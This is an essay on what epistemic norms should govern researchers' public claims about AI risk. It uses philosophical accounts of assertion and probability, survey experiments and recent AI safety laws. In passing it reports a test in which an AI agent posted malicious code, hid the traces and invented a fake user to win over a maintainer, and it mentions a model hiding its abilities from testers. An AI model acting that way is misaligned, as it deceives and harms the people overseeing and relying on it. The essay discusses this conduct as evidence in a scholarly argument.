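# What Epistemic Norms Should Govern Researchers' Public Claims About AI Risk

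## What researchers say in public about AI risk

Epistemic norms are standards for what a person may reasonably believe, and may tell others, given their knowledge and evidence. Courts and scientific journals have developed such norms over a long time, but researchers who speak publicly about the dangers of artificial intelligence have no agreed set. Many of them warn of *existential risk*, or "x-risk", which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others reply that the warnings have no scientific basis, or that acting on them would make matters worse. Both groups speak through books, lectures, podcasts and open letters to people who mostly have no training in the subject. Norms for both would specify what a speaker needs to know, believe or have evidence for before making such claims.

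Five statements show how differently people phrase these claims.

1. "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies." Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, gave this title to the book they published in September 2025.
2. "I think there is a high risk of an AI takeover," Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto on 9 November 2026, "within the next 3 years." He was opening the Hinton Lectures, which the AI Safety Foundation, in *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, advertised to the general public. The journalist Paul Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, took down the words, which Christiano introduced as his most important sentence.
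3. "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year." This is Christiano again, a week later, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked him to put a figure on AIs taking over or disempowering humanity.
4. "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," begins a 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published in May 2023. It ends "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, among them the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
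5. Policies that restrict AI development are "likely to increase x-risk." Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton and prominent critics of AI doom forecasts, wrote this in July 2024 in their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*.

### What kind of act each statement is

An *assertion* is the act of putting something forward as true, as in "the bridge is closed". Yudkowsky and Soares's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an assertion without *hedges*, which are words like "probably" or "we think" that signal a position weaker than knowledge. Titles often exaggerate, but Yudkowsky and Soares insist in the book that they are not exaggerating. They define "it" as an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, built with anything like today's methods and understanding.

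Their claim is conditional, so it does not commit them to thinking that everyone will die. They could be confident that governments will stop anyone from building the machine. They do need grounds for claiming that building it would kill everyone. They allow no exceptions, so one such machine that left people alive would prove them wrong.

Christiano softened his sentence twice, with "I think" and with "risk". A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or a percentage, and "high risk" sounds like a credence with the number left out. Asked of himself what "high" meant, he found it hard to say, as Wells tells it. He did offer that if development goes on as fast as possible, takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real risk was lower, because he hoped governments would step in. If T is takeover within three years and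 F is full-speed development, then

P(T) = P(T | F) × P(F) + P(T | not F) × P(not F)

and the coin flip supplies only P(T | F), about 0.5. Somebody who gave full speed an even chance, and put the risk at 20% otherwise, would arrive at 0.25 + 0.10, or 35% overall. Those two inputs are made up for the example. Without Christiano's own values for them, nobody can turn his coin flip into an overall figure.

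Reporters dropped the condition almost immediately. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, wrote of a coin toss "over the next year or so", which omits the full-speed assumption and most of the three years. Wells's own subheading was that AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano had told the room that for most people in it "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". This claim is weaker than it sounds. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths there. If AI kills a given listener with probability p, and cancer causes a quarter of the remaining deaths, AI is the most likely cause when p exceeds (1 − p)/4, that is, when p exceeds one in five.

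The event a probability refers to matters as much as the number. By takeover, Christiano meant that AI systems "call the shots" and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. But he considered a takeover an existential catastrophe even if people survived, because it would end human self-determination, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mean extinction.

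His answer to Patel was a coarse numerical credence, since any probability above 5.5% is nearer to 10% than to 1% by subtraction, and any above about 3.2% is nearer by ratio. He added that the figure would be "significantly more" than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. At the lectures, according to Wilkins, he had said "maybe 20 percent" for a one-year disaster. The two answers conflict less than they appear to, because the disaster he described at the lectures included being caught up in collateral damage, and a broader event cannot be less probable than a narrower one.

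Geoffrey Hinton, who hosts the lectures and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is the source of a more famous figure, 10% to 20%. Reports differ on what it measures. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) gives it as the chance that AI causes societal collapse, while *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) gives it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. Extinction would bring collapse with it, but a collapse could leave survivors, so the chance of collapse should be the larger of the two. In August 2026 Hinton told CNN that such estimates amount to a "wild guess". In September, according to the Chinese news report *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (凤凰网, 2026), he told the BBC that 10% did not seem unreasonable to him, that nobody knows how to make a proper estimate, and that it would be foolish to put the risk at only 1%. These remarks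 are consistent if his evidence rules out very low values but doesn't support any particular higher one. In late November, when Siobhan Kennedy asked him whether AI might exterminate mankind, he spoke of "a significant chance" and gave no number (*‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, 2026).

Hinton told the *Guardian* in October, in an interview that Constantin summarised, that he was pointing to a serious risk and not making a *prediction*, which is an assertion that something will happen. His statement was a *warning*, which tells people of a danger so that they can act on it. He compared the risk to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board. Nobody would board at 3% either, so he can call his number a guess and still think the warning sound, as long as he has good reason to think the chance is not negligible. The comparison assumes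 that people lose little by staying off the bus, which his opponents dispute. If stopping AI development is expensive, or dangerous in its own right, it matters a great deal whether the chance is 10% or 0.1%.

The signatories of the 2023 sentence recommended a priority without giving a probability or a date. They assumed that there is a risk of extinction to mitigate, and they need grounds for that assumption, but the rest of the recommendation depends partly on values. A person could sign in good conscience whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%. (The section on expert opinion and joint statements covers the harder question of what exactly a signature commits a person to.) In October 2026, Hinton and about 400 other scientists signed a more specific recommendation, for an international body that would keep a record of containment failures and set containment standards for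 AI models able to hack.

Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptics, but they too have given a kind of warning about x-risk, which they say is probably higher with restrictions than without them. That could be true even if both levels were tiny. The claim appeared in an essay whose main thesis is that estimates of AI existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. The two positions are consistent, because people can know that something raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is. The claim still needs grounds, however, since it compares two futures that nobody has observed. Narayanan and Kapoor promised the argument for a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which came out in April 2025. It argues that restrictions concentrate AI in a few hands, create single points of failure and leave society less able to absorb shocks. They may have had these reasons all along, but readers waited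 nine months to see them. A norm could require researchers to have grounds when they make a claim, or to show those grounds as well.

### Epistemic standards and other standards

A *norm of assertion* is a rule about the epistemic position a speaker must be in to assert something properly, such as knowing it or having strong evidence for it. Philosophers disagree over whether the speaker needs knowledge, belief or good grounds, and stating how confident one is in a claim may need a rule of its own. Such a rule doesn't settle whether somebody ought to have spoken, which also depends on honesty, consequences and sometimes the law.

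Public arguments about AI risk tend to mix complaints about evidence, prudence and honesty. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, criticized Hinton's figure on a podcast in September 2026. As Scribner reports, Huang said that the 10% was "not grounded on science". This is a fair epistemic complaint about a number that Hinton himself calls a wild guess. Huang also called such predictions "hurtful" because they might scare young people away from college. This is a complaint about prudence, and it would apply equally to a well-grounded forecast. On other occasions he has suggested that some of the talk serves to generate business for the cybersecurity industry, calling the speakers' honesty into question.

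People are honest when they say what they believe, whether or not they have good evidence for it. A sincere guess is honest but poorly grounded, while an executive who has strong evidence of danger and tells reporters that all is well is dishonest. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, accuses the industry of something close to this dishonesty. According to 凤凰网, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words in the press to sound reasonable, and that he has heard the same people voice fear in private.

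Wilkins makes a different complaint about Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. He asks why researchers like Christiano keep working at their companies if they believe the products could wipe out humanity. This may be a good question about Christiano's conduct, but it has no bearing on whether he is right, which has to be judged on his evidence. According to Shivaune Field's *‘Sock puppets’* (2026), part of the evidence he offered in Toronto was a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An AI agent built by Anthropic posted malicious code on GitHub, hid the traces, and invented a second user to win over the code's human maintainer. The test is solid evidence that current systems sometimes deceive people to finish a task. Concluding that there is a high risk of takeover within three years requires several further claims about how capable the systems will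 become and how well people will contain them, and the conclusion depends mostly on those claims.

The same test applies to reassuring claims. Huang said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong." A single correct prediction would refute that. Constantin reports that Hinton offered one in reply, saying that not long ago the idea of AI agents going rogue and communicating among themselves seemed to people like science fiction, "and it's all happened". Huang's company, Nvidia, makes its money from AI chips, which is a reason to check his claim but not evidence against it.

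Legal standards are different. Kennedy remarks that buyers of Anthropic's newly listed shares cannot complain that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, never warned them. Securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks to investors, but a company can comply without knowing, or even thinking it likely, that the harm will occur. A warning that meets this standard may tell the public very little about what its author believes.

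A speaker can also break a norm without deserving blame for it. Suppose a park ranger reads an official notice and tells a walker that a bridge is closed, but the notice is a day out of date and the bridge has reopened. If speakers must know what they assert, she broke the rule, since nobody can know something false, but she doesn't deserve blame. A man who invents the closure to get rid of the walker does deserve blame, even if the bridge happens to be shut that day. A researcher who tells a newspaper that a model is safe, relying on a careful evaluation that later proves faulty, is in the ranger's position. So a critic who shows that a claim about AI was improper has not yet shown that the speaker was careless, and a speaker with a good excuse has not shown that the claim was proper.

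### Why the public has a stake in the answer

*AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Alice Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying in Toronto that the field's recent course had been "extremely alarming" to "people who have been tracking closely". Most of his listeners had presumably not been tracking it closely, and they could not catch up that evening, run the safety tests themselves or examine models that the companies have not released. Lay people sometimes cannot even be sure whose claim they are hearing. In September 2026 the press worldwide reported an estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), relaying a BBC report, credits the estimate to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, while 凤凰网 credits it to Coxon.

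Overstating AI risk could hold back a technology that might do enormous good, while understating it could lead to human extinction. The public can't simply follow the researchers, because they disagree about the size of the risk and what would reduce it. Christiano told Patel that the leading AI companies should pause further work on better algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets from thieves. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting development would probably increase the danger. Voters who want less risk have to decide whom to believe, but they can check very little of what either side says.

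## Whether a flat claim requires knowledge, belief or good grounds

A listener who cannot check a claim has to trust that the speaker was in a position to make it. For about thirty years philosophers have argued over what that position is when the claim is flat, meaning that it contains no hedge and no number. (Claims that state a probability raise problems of their own, which the next section covers.)

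Two sentences make a fair test of the three main answers: knowledge, belief and good grounds. One is Yudkowsky and Soares's title, "If anyone builds it, everyone dies," and the other is an invented reassurance of the same form, "If anyone builds it, we'll be fine." They can't both be true, but both could be false, since a superintelligence might kill half of humanity.

### The knowledge norm

Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, put the *knowledge norm* in its current form in 1996: assert something only if you know it. Much of his evidence concerns what sounds wrong. "It is raining but I don't know that it is raining" might well be true of somebody in a windowless office, yet nobody could sensibly say it. Write p for "it is raining" and K for "the speaker knows that". If assertion requires knowledge, a speaker who asserts the whole sentence has to know the whole sentence:

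K(p and not Kp)

Suppose someone knew that "p, but I don't know that p" was true. Anyone who knows two things together knows each of them, so this person would know p and would also know that they don't know p. Nobody can know something false, so they wouldn't know p, which is a contradiction. If a flat claim requires knowledge, no speaker could ever be in a position to assert the sentence, which would explain why it sounds absurd. "Everyone will die, but I don't know that" and "We'll be fine, but I don't know that" sound absurd in the same way.

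Williamson also argues from lotteries. Suppose a lottery has sold a million tickets and drawn the winner, but you haven't heard the result. If you tell a friend "Your ticket didn't win", you have a 99.9999% chance of being right, but many people feel that you shouldn't say it so flatly. Selling more tickets would raise that probability, but the claim would still seem wrong to make, so the problem seems to be that you don't know it's true. If this is correct, a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 99% on purely probabilistic grounds should not flatly say that everyone will die, and one who puts it at 0.1% on the same kind of grounds should not flatly say that we'll be fine.

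Williamson also noticed that hearers can nearly always answer an assertion with "How do you know?", even when the speaker mentioned only the rain and not her own knowledge. Matthew Benton's *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion* adds that ruder challenges, such as "You don't know that!", reject the speaker's right to make the claim. People also decline to answer questions by saying "I don't know", which would be a strange excuse if answering didn't require knowledge.

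Peter Pagin and Neri Marsili, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, find the argument from "How do you know?" the weakest of these. Hearers also ask "Are you sure?" and "How can you be certain?", so the same reasoning would show that assertion requires certainty. Peter Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, observes that nobody accepts a speaker's good reasons and then also asks how she knows. The question seems to be a request for grounds. Benton himself gives lottery cases little weight, because people's judgements about them differ.

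The rain sentence is harder to explain away. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, answer that stronger disclaimers sound just as bad. "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost" is as odd as the rain sentence, so by Williamson's reasoning people may assert only what they would bet their lives on. A grocery clerk who tells a customer that the squash is in aisle 4 has no such confidence. Mandelkern and Dorst also imagine a game-show contestant who admits that she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began. When the host makes her guess, she says "The war started in 1760." They find her answer proper, although everybody has just heard that she doesn't know. Defenders of the knowledge norm reply that people prefer "My guess is that the war started in 1760."

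Mandelkern and Dorst suggest that speakers must act certain while making an assertion, whatever they privately think, though they admit they are puzzled about why such a rule would exist. If they are right, some of the certainty in "everyone dies" comes from its being an assertion, and a reader who takes it as a measure of the authors' confidence may think them more confident than they are.

Under the knowledge norm, at most one of the test sentences can be proper, because at most one is true. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their introduction that some predictions are easy even when nobody can predict the details. An ice cube in hot water will melt, although nobody can say where each molecule will go. They are right that knowing an outcome doesn't require tracing every step towards it. But people know about ice cubes from well-tested physics and long experience, and nobody has any experience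 of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a theory of how it would behave that is dependable without such experience, and so does anyone who says we'd be fine. If Hinton is right that nobody knows how to make a proper estimate of the risk, both sentences break the norm. Their speakers could still say "I think everyone would die" or "I expect we'd be fine".

### The belief norm

The *belief norm* is weaker. It requires only that you believe what you assert. Kent Bach, who defends it, argues that announcing a mere hunch seems wrong because belief has a stricter norm of its own. Somebody who sincerely announces a hunch has broken the norm for belief but not the norm for assertion. Under Bach's norm, both test sentences are proper if their speakers believe them, and critics should object to the beliefs.

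Mandelkern and Dorst go further, because they think belief itself requires little confidence. In one of their examples, Liam thinks his friend John is 55% likely to bring Indian food to dinner, 25% likely to bring Chinese, 15% Thai and 5% Italian. When somebody asks what John will bring, "He'll bring Indian" is a natural reply. In another, Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. "It'll be Claire" seems a fine answer to "Who do you think will win?", though she has only a 25% chance. They explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. "John will bring some kind of food" is safer than "He'll bring Indian" but useless. On their account, a speaker should say the strongest thing she believes about the question, and what she believes is her best guess.

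They support this with the way people ask for and report assertions. To get somebody to say "Joe will win", people ordinarily ask "What do you think will happen in the race?", not "What are you certain of about the race?" Someone who hears "Joe will win" can report that the speaker thinks so, but can't safely report that the speaker is sure.

This view has a surprising consequence for claims about AI. Imagine a researcher with these credences about what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence:

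- everyone dies: 40%
- people survive under the machines' control: 25%
- a disaster leaves some survivors: 20%
- things go well: 15%

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that everyone dies, and that no other single outcome is as likely. If an interviewer asks her what would happen, her best guess is that everyone dies, and she may say so flatly. If he asks whether everyone would die, her best guess is no, and she may say that flatly too. Her evidence and credences are the same in both cases, and either answer could become a headline.

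Mandelkern and Dorst think some settings are stricter. Witnesses under oath should not just say whatever they think, and nobody should say "It's open" to a man who urgently needs to deposit a cheque unless they are sure the bank is open. People in a conversation can raise or lower the standard as they go, for example by asking "How do you know?" Readers of a book title can't do that, and a warning about extinction is more like the answer about the bank than a guess about dinner.

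### The reasonableness norm

Igor Douven and Jennifer Lackey defend a *reasonableness norm*, which says you should assert something only if it is reasonable for you to believe it, whether or not you do. One argument for it comes from honest mistakes. Pagin and Marsili describe a man who tells a friend that he has a cat at home, not knowing that thieves have just taken it. His claim is false, so he breaks the knowledge norm, but it's hard to see what else he should have said. If he had denied it, he would have been trying to lie, even though his denial would have been true.

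Williamson replies that an assertion can be reasonable without being permissible. On his view, the man broke the rule but has an excellent excuse, like the park ranger who relied on an out-of-date notice. Critics object that if reasonably believing that you are following a rule always excuses you, it would be simpler to make reasonable belief the rule.

Lackey's best-known argument concerns *selfless assertion*. Stella, a schoolteacher, is a firm creationist, though she recognises that the scientific evidence favours evolution. In class she says "Homo sapiens evolved from Homo erectus." She neither believes nor knows this, yet as a teacher she seems to have said the right thing. Four experiments that John Turri reports in *Selfless Assertions* cast some doubt on the example. His participants took selfless speakers to believe and know what they said, so by their judgment Stella would satisfy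 the knowledge norm. The results are good evidence that readers resist part of Lackey's story, but they leave open whether a teacher who really did disbelieve the sentence should say it.

Jonathan Kvanvig also thinks that a speaker needs justification rather than knowledge, but he would not excuse Stella, because he requires her to believe what she says. Her justification must also be strong enough that only bad luck could keep the belief from being knowledge. Mikkel Gerken adds that speakers must be able to state their reasons, which rules out researchers' appeals to an expert instinct they can't explain.

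A false assertion still seems defective even when the speaker had good grounds for it. Marsili explains this by treating truth as the aim of assertion, so that a speaker who makes a well-grounded but false claim has failed to achieve that aim without breaking a rule.

Under the reasonableness norm, the two test sentences need more support than their defenders sometimes notice. It can be reasonable to take a danger seriously, and to act on it, without being reasonable to believe that the disaster would happen. Hinton's 10% justifies a warning but falls far short of justifying "everyone dies". A series of reasonable steps also doesn't guarantee a reasonable conclusion. Mandelkern and Dorst mention a gala for which 98 guests have accepted, each 99% likely to come. If the guests decide independently, the chance that all of them come is about 37%. An argument for doom or for safety that needs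 many premises has the same problem unless the premises support one another. So Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is proper under this norm if their whole case makes it reasonable to believe that nobody would survive, and the reassurance is proper if the evidence makes it reasonable to believe that we would be fine. If the evidence is mixed, neither speaker should make a flat claim.

### What ordinary speakers accept

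Graham treats the norm of assertion as a social norm, a standard that people in a community hold one another to, so researchers can look for it by asking members of the public about invented cases. In *The test of truth* (2013), Turri recruited 66 Americans online and told them about Maria, who owns so many watches that she keeps an inventory, which is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. Half the participants read that the inventory was right, and half that it was wrong. Turri asked whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch. Only 3% said no when she had it, but more than 80% said no when she didn't, although her evidence was the same. Turri concluded that assertion requires at least truth, and in later work he argued that it requires knowledge.

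Other researchers suspected that the word "should" had affected the answers. An adviser who knows the facts might say that Maria shouldn't claim to own the watch, meaning only that she wants to tell the truth and would fail. This advice is about reaching her goal and doesn't imply that she would break a rule. Marsili and Wiegmann (2021), in *Should I say that?*, repeated Turri's experiment and then asked people who had answered no what they meant. Of those who had to pick one of two explanations, 64% chose that Maria would fail in her intention to tell the truth without violating a rule, and 35% chose that she would also violate one. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel had already tried "permitted" instead of "should" in 2019, and both teams asked about a claim that Maria had already made. Graham collects the results, all of which concern her false but well-grounded claim.

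| Question | Study | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Should Maria tell her guest that she has the watch? | Turri | over 80% no |
| The same question | Reuter and Brössel | about 69% no, 19% yes |
| The same question | Marsili and Wiegmann | 89% no |
| Is Maria permitted to tell her guest this? | Reuter and Brössel | about 77% yes, 14% no |
| Maria should have told her guest this. | Marsili and Wiegmann | 82% agree |
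| Maria should not have told her guest this. | Marsili and Wiegmann | 73% disagree |

Markus Kneer found the same in the United States, Germany and Japan. His participants accepted false claims if the speaker had good evidence and rejected true ones if she had none, as Kneer and Marsili report in *The truth about assertion and retraction*.

Defenders of the knowledge norm can reply that people who call Maria's claim permissible might only be excusing her. Turri and Peter Blouw found a similar effect when they described a driver who does 65 miles an hour in a 55 zone because a mechanic has accidentally left her speedometer reading low. About half their participants denied that she was doing anything incorrect, but when participants could say that she had broken the rule unintentionally, well over 90% did. Marsili and Wiegmann tested this explanation with the 155 people who had approved of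 Maria's claim. Even when they could answer that she had broken the rules of conversation inadvertently, 139 answered that she had broken no rule. With different wording, about a quarter of those who approved chose the excusing answer. Turri hasn't conceded, and in *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* he reports that Kneer's early studies contained a confound and that removing it brought back the original pattern.

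For now the evidence favours good grounds over knowledge, though the large effect of a single word is a reason for caution. The experiments are also a limited guide to claims about AI. Maria's inventory covers plain facts and is almost always right, so participants could see that her grounds were excellent, whereas no researcher has a source on superintelligence with a known error rate. Participants forgave a well-grounded speaker for being wrong, but they might not accept a flat claim about something that has never happened.

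### Whether the standard changes with the setting

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a single standard. Pagin and Marsili give the example of a cook who defrosts a curry that he dimly remembers making for a vegan dinner. If his guest merely dislikes cheese, he can say "There's no cheese in this." If she has a deadly allergy, he needs better evidence. Gerken and Rachel McKinnon argue that the grounds a speaker needs depend partly on the stakes. In Turri's experiments the stakes made little difference. Between 65% and 74% of participants said that Maria should not make the false claim, whether a neighbour, an insurance appraiser or a federal prosecutor was asking. But they were answering the ambiguous "should" question.

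If false alarms do little harm, someone offering reassurance about extinction needs more evidence than someone warning of it, because extinction would be the highest stake. Critics of the warnings think that false alarms do a lot of harm, because they could delay medicines or concentrate power. People who disagree about those harms will also disagree about how much evidence each claim needs.

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg makes the standard depend on disagreement. In his 2015 book *Assertion*, he considers *systematic* disputes, in which many competent people on each side disagree about a web of connected questions, and each side has heard the other's best arguments and still defends its view. In such a dispute, he argues, somebody is badly wrong on a large scale, and neither side can show that it's the other one. So each side has reason to doubt its own reliability on the subject, and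 its members don't know what they assert. They may not even have good enough grounds for believing it. Yet philosophers and politicians flatly assert contested views every day, and few people think they are all acting improperly.

Goldberg's solution is that an assertion must meet whatever standard the speaker and audience mutually take to apply. That standard is ordinarily high, but it drops when both understand that nobody is in a position to know. A speaker may then assert a view that she is ready to defend with reasons. A defender of the knowledge norm can answer that these speakers are at fault, or that they are doing something weaker than asserting. Turri takes the second option, ranking conjecturing, asserting and guaranteeing by the credibility each requires and keeping each requirement fixed.

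The dispute over AI risk has most of the features that Goldberg describes. On his view, researchers at an AI seminar could properly assert either "everyone dies" or "we'll be fine" as a position they undertake to defend. But the lower standard applies only if the audience knows about the disagreement, and somebody who picks up a book at an airport may not. The author can say plainly that many experts think she is wrong, but she then gives up some of her claim on the reader's trust. As Pagin and Marsili explain, Goldberg thinks that a demanding norm is what entitles people to believe what others tell them. Under a lower norm, a listener still gets a view worth considering but has much less reason to take it on the speaker's word.

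Goldberg's proposal could also reward people for prolonging a dispute. A company could lower the standard for its own denials by paying people to dispute its product's dangers. He can reply that only honest disagreement among competent people counts, but outsiders often can't tell whether disagreement is honest.

Herman Cappelen goes further and concludes from the way standards vary that there is no such act as assertion with rules of its own. On his view, ordinary standards of prudence, politeness and morality apply to what people say, differently on each occasion. Pagin and Marsili, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*, make a point that helps him. Chess players rarely disagree about the rules of chess, and when they do they look them up, but philosophers can't agree on the supposed rule of assertion even though they all make assertions. Benton answers that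 Cappelen never explains the patterns of speech that support the knowledge norm, such as the oddity of the rain sentence.

If Cappelen is right, the claim "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" breaks no rule of assertion. People could still criticize it as reckless or misleading, and they could agree on a standard for researchers who address the public, just as courts have special rules for witnesses without deriving them from the nature of speech.

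### Three speakers

The norms differ most clearly when a speaker has one of the usual qualifications but lacks another. A programmer might spend a long night with a chatbot that seemed to beg for its life, then tell a reporter the next morning, "If anyone builds it, everyone dies." He is sincere but has no other evidence. The belief norm allows his claim, though Bach would criticize him for believing it, while the knowledge and reasonableness norms rule it out. An investor who says "we'll be fine" because earlier scares came to nothing is in the same position. The public seems to agree with the stricter norms here, since Kneer's participants judged that a hunch is not enough to assert something.

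A safety evaluator has the opposite problem. Her team's careful tests, which outside experts have checked, all indicate that a new model gives no real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, but she still feels that it does. If she tells a journalist "This model doesn't help people make biological weapons", she breaks the knowledge and belief norms but satisfies Lackey's. Coxon complains about a similar case, in which executives reassure the press and confess fear in private. On Lackey's view, they may have spoken properly if the evidence supports the reassurance.

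Stella's faith has no bearing on fossils, but an experienced evaluator's unease may be a response to something the tests missed. If it is, her total evidence no longer supports the flat claim, and Lackey's norm forbids it too. She can easily avoid the problem by saying "Our tests found no real help," which she knows, believes and has excellent grounds for.

Finally, a columnist reads a paper claiming that a certain model hides its abilities from testers, and she reports this as fact. The paper is a hoax, but a year later testers discover that the model does hide its abilities. She believed her claim but didn't know it, because it was true only by coincidence. Her grounds were good if the paper would have fooled a careful reader, but not if it was an obvious hoax. She will probably get credit for being right either way. One such success is very little evidence about whether to trust her next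 column, so later sections cover whole records of prediction.

### The reasonableness standard in law

California has written something close to the reasonableness norm into law. SB 53, signed in September 2025, added section 22757.12 to the California Business and Professions Code. Subdivision (e) bars frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. It also bars large frontier developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Both rules exempt any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances."

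A developer therefore avoids liability for a false statement only if it spoke honestly and had good grounds. These conditions resemble Kvanvig's view, on which a speaker needs both belief and justification. A company that sincerely announced on weak evidence that its model was safe would be liable if the statement was false, but not if it happened to be true. If the evaluator's reassurance proved false, her private doubts would make it harder for her company to show good faith.

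The law binds companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but not independent researchers, authors or journalists. It covers a developer's statements only about its own models, so it might not cover a laboratory's claim that AI in general is harmless. Staff of the California Assembly noted that amendments added the exemption and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face the penalty, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company just over that threshold, the maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

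A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that companies would respond to the law by saying nothing about catastrophic risk. The exemption partly addresses this worry, since it protects honest and careful statements even if they prove false. The law's disclosure rules also help. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), large developers must publish assessments of catastrophic risk and report to the state, normally every three months, on risks from models they use internally. Interviews and blog posts remain voluntary, and a cautious lawyer may well advise companies not to discuss catastrophic risk in them.

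New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set a different standard. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from *knowingly* making false or materially misleading statements in or about their safety documents, so a company that sincerely but carelessly made a false statement would not have broken this rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. From 1 January 2027, the state's attorney general can sue large developers for false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

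Neither state regulates the authors, academics and podcast guests who make many of the public claims about extinction. A law that tried to would probably fail in court, because the Supreme Court held in 2012 that the First Amendment protects even some deliberate lies.

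## What someone asserts when they state a probability

Few researchers make claims as unqualified as Yudkowsky and Soares's title. Far more give a probability, as in "There is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction this century." This sentence contains no "I think", so grammatically it is as unqualified as "The bridge is closed". But people can check whether a bridge is closed by looking at it, while even those alive in 2101, who will know that humanity survived the century, will be unable to observe whether the chance of extinction had been 10%.

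### Three readings of "10%"

What a speaker needs in order to state a probability depends on what she is asserting. The philosopher MacFarlane (2019), in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, lists four things that someone who calls an event likely might be talking about. Two of them don't fit extinction by AI. An objective chance is a feature of the physical world, like a radium atom's chance of decaying within the hour, and no physical theory assigns one to it. A frequency is a proportion of similar cases, like the share of house fires that kill somebody, and there are no past centuries with advanced AI to count. The other two are the speaker's own confidence and the support that the evidence gives. MacFarlane's essay is mainly about a further possibility, that she is directly expressing an opinion that comes in degrees.

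Suppose she is *reporting* her own credence, as if she had said "I am 10% confident that AI will cause human extinction this century." Then the sentence is true if she has that confidence, and she only needs to be sincere. Even the programmer whose only evidence was a night with a pleading chatbot could properly say it. Interviewers often ask for such a report with "What's your p(doom)?", slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. But two people's reports of their own credences can't contradict each other. If Hinton reported 10% and Jensen Huang reported 0.01%, both could be right, because each would be describing his own confidence. Huang's complaint that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science" would also be beside the point, since nobody needs science to report their own confidence. Yet Huang plainly thought he was disagreeing with Hinton about AI.

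She might instead mean that the evidence researchers have so far makes extinction this century 10% likely. To be justified, she must have that evidence, and it must support 10% rather than 2% or 40%. Huang's complaint would then be fair. But she hasn't specified whose evidence she means. A researcher inside an AI company has seen models that the public hasn't, so the risk could be 10% on her evidence and 3% on the published evidence, and two people who stated those figures would both be right. The evidence might also support no particular number, as Hinton suggests when he says that nobody knows how to make a proper estimate.

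Sarah Moss, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, defends a different reading in her 2018 book *Probabilistic Knowledge*. Someone who says "It's raining" *expresses* a belief, but she is talking about the weather, not her own mind or her evidence. Moss thinks probability claims work the same way. Someone who says extinction is 10% likely expresses a 10% credence, but she is talking about extinction. On this view, to believe that extinction is 10% likely is to have a 10% credence in it.

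Moss states this precisely with *probability spaces*, as Easwaran's (2018) review of *Probabilistic Knowledge* explains. A probability space is a set of ways the world might be, with probabilities assigned to them. The content of "There is a 10% chance of extinction" is the set of spaces that give extinction a probability of 10%. According to Greco's *Review of Probabilistic Knowledge, by Sarah Moss*, listeners who accept the claim remove from their shared assumptions every space that gives extinction any other probability. No space gives it both 10% and 0.1%, so people who state those two figures contradict each other, even if they haven't agreed on whose evidence counts.

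Many opinions are too vague for a single number. Greco takes seriously the possibility that he will have grandchildren who live past 200, but he would find it very hard to say how likely it is. Moss and others therefore represent a person's opinion by a set of probability spaces, which might assign extinction probabilities from 2% to 30%. Someone with that opinion who says "10%" is expressing a credence she doesn't quite have, but she could sincerely say "somewhere between 2% and 30%".

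Moss also accepts the knowledge norm. Under that norm, a speaker who expresses a 10% credence in extinction must know that extinction is 10% likely, so credences must be able to be knowledge.

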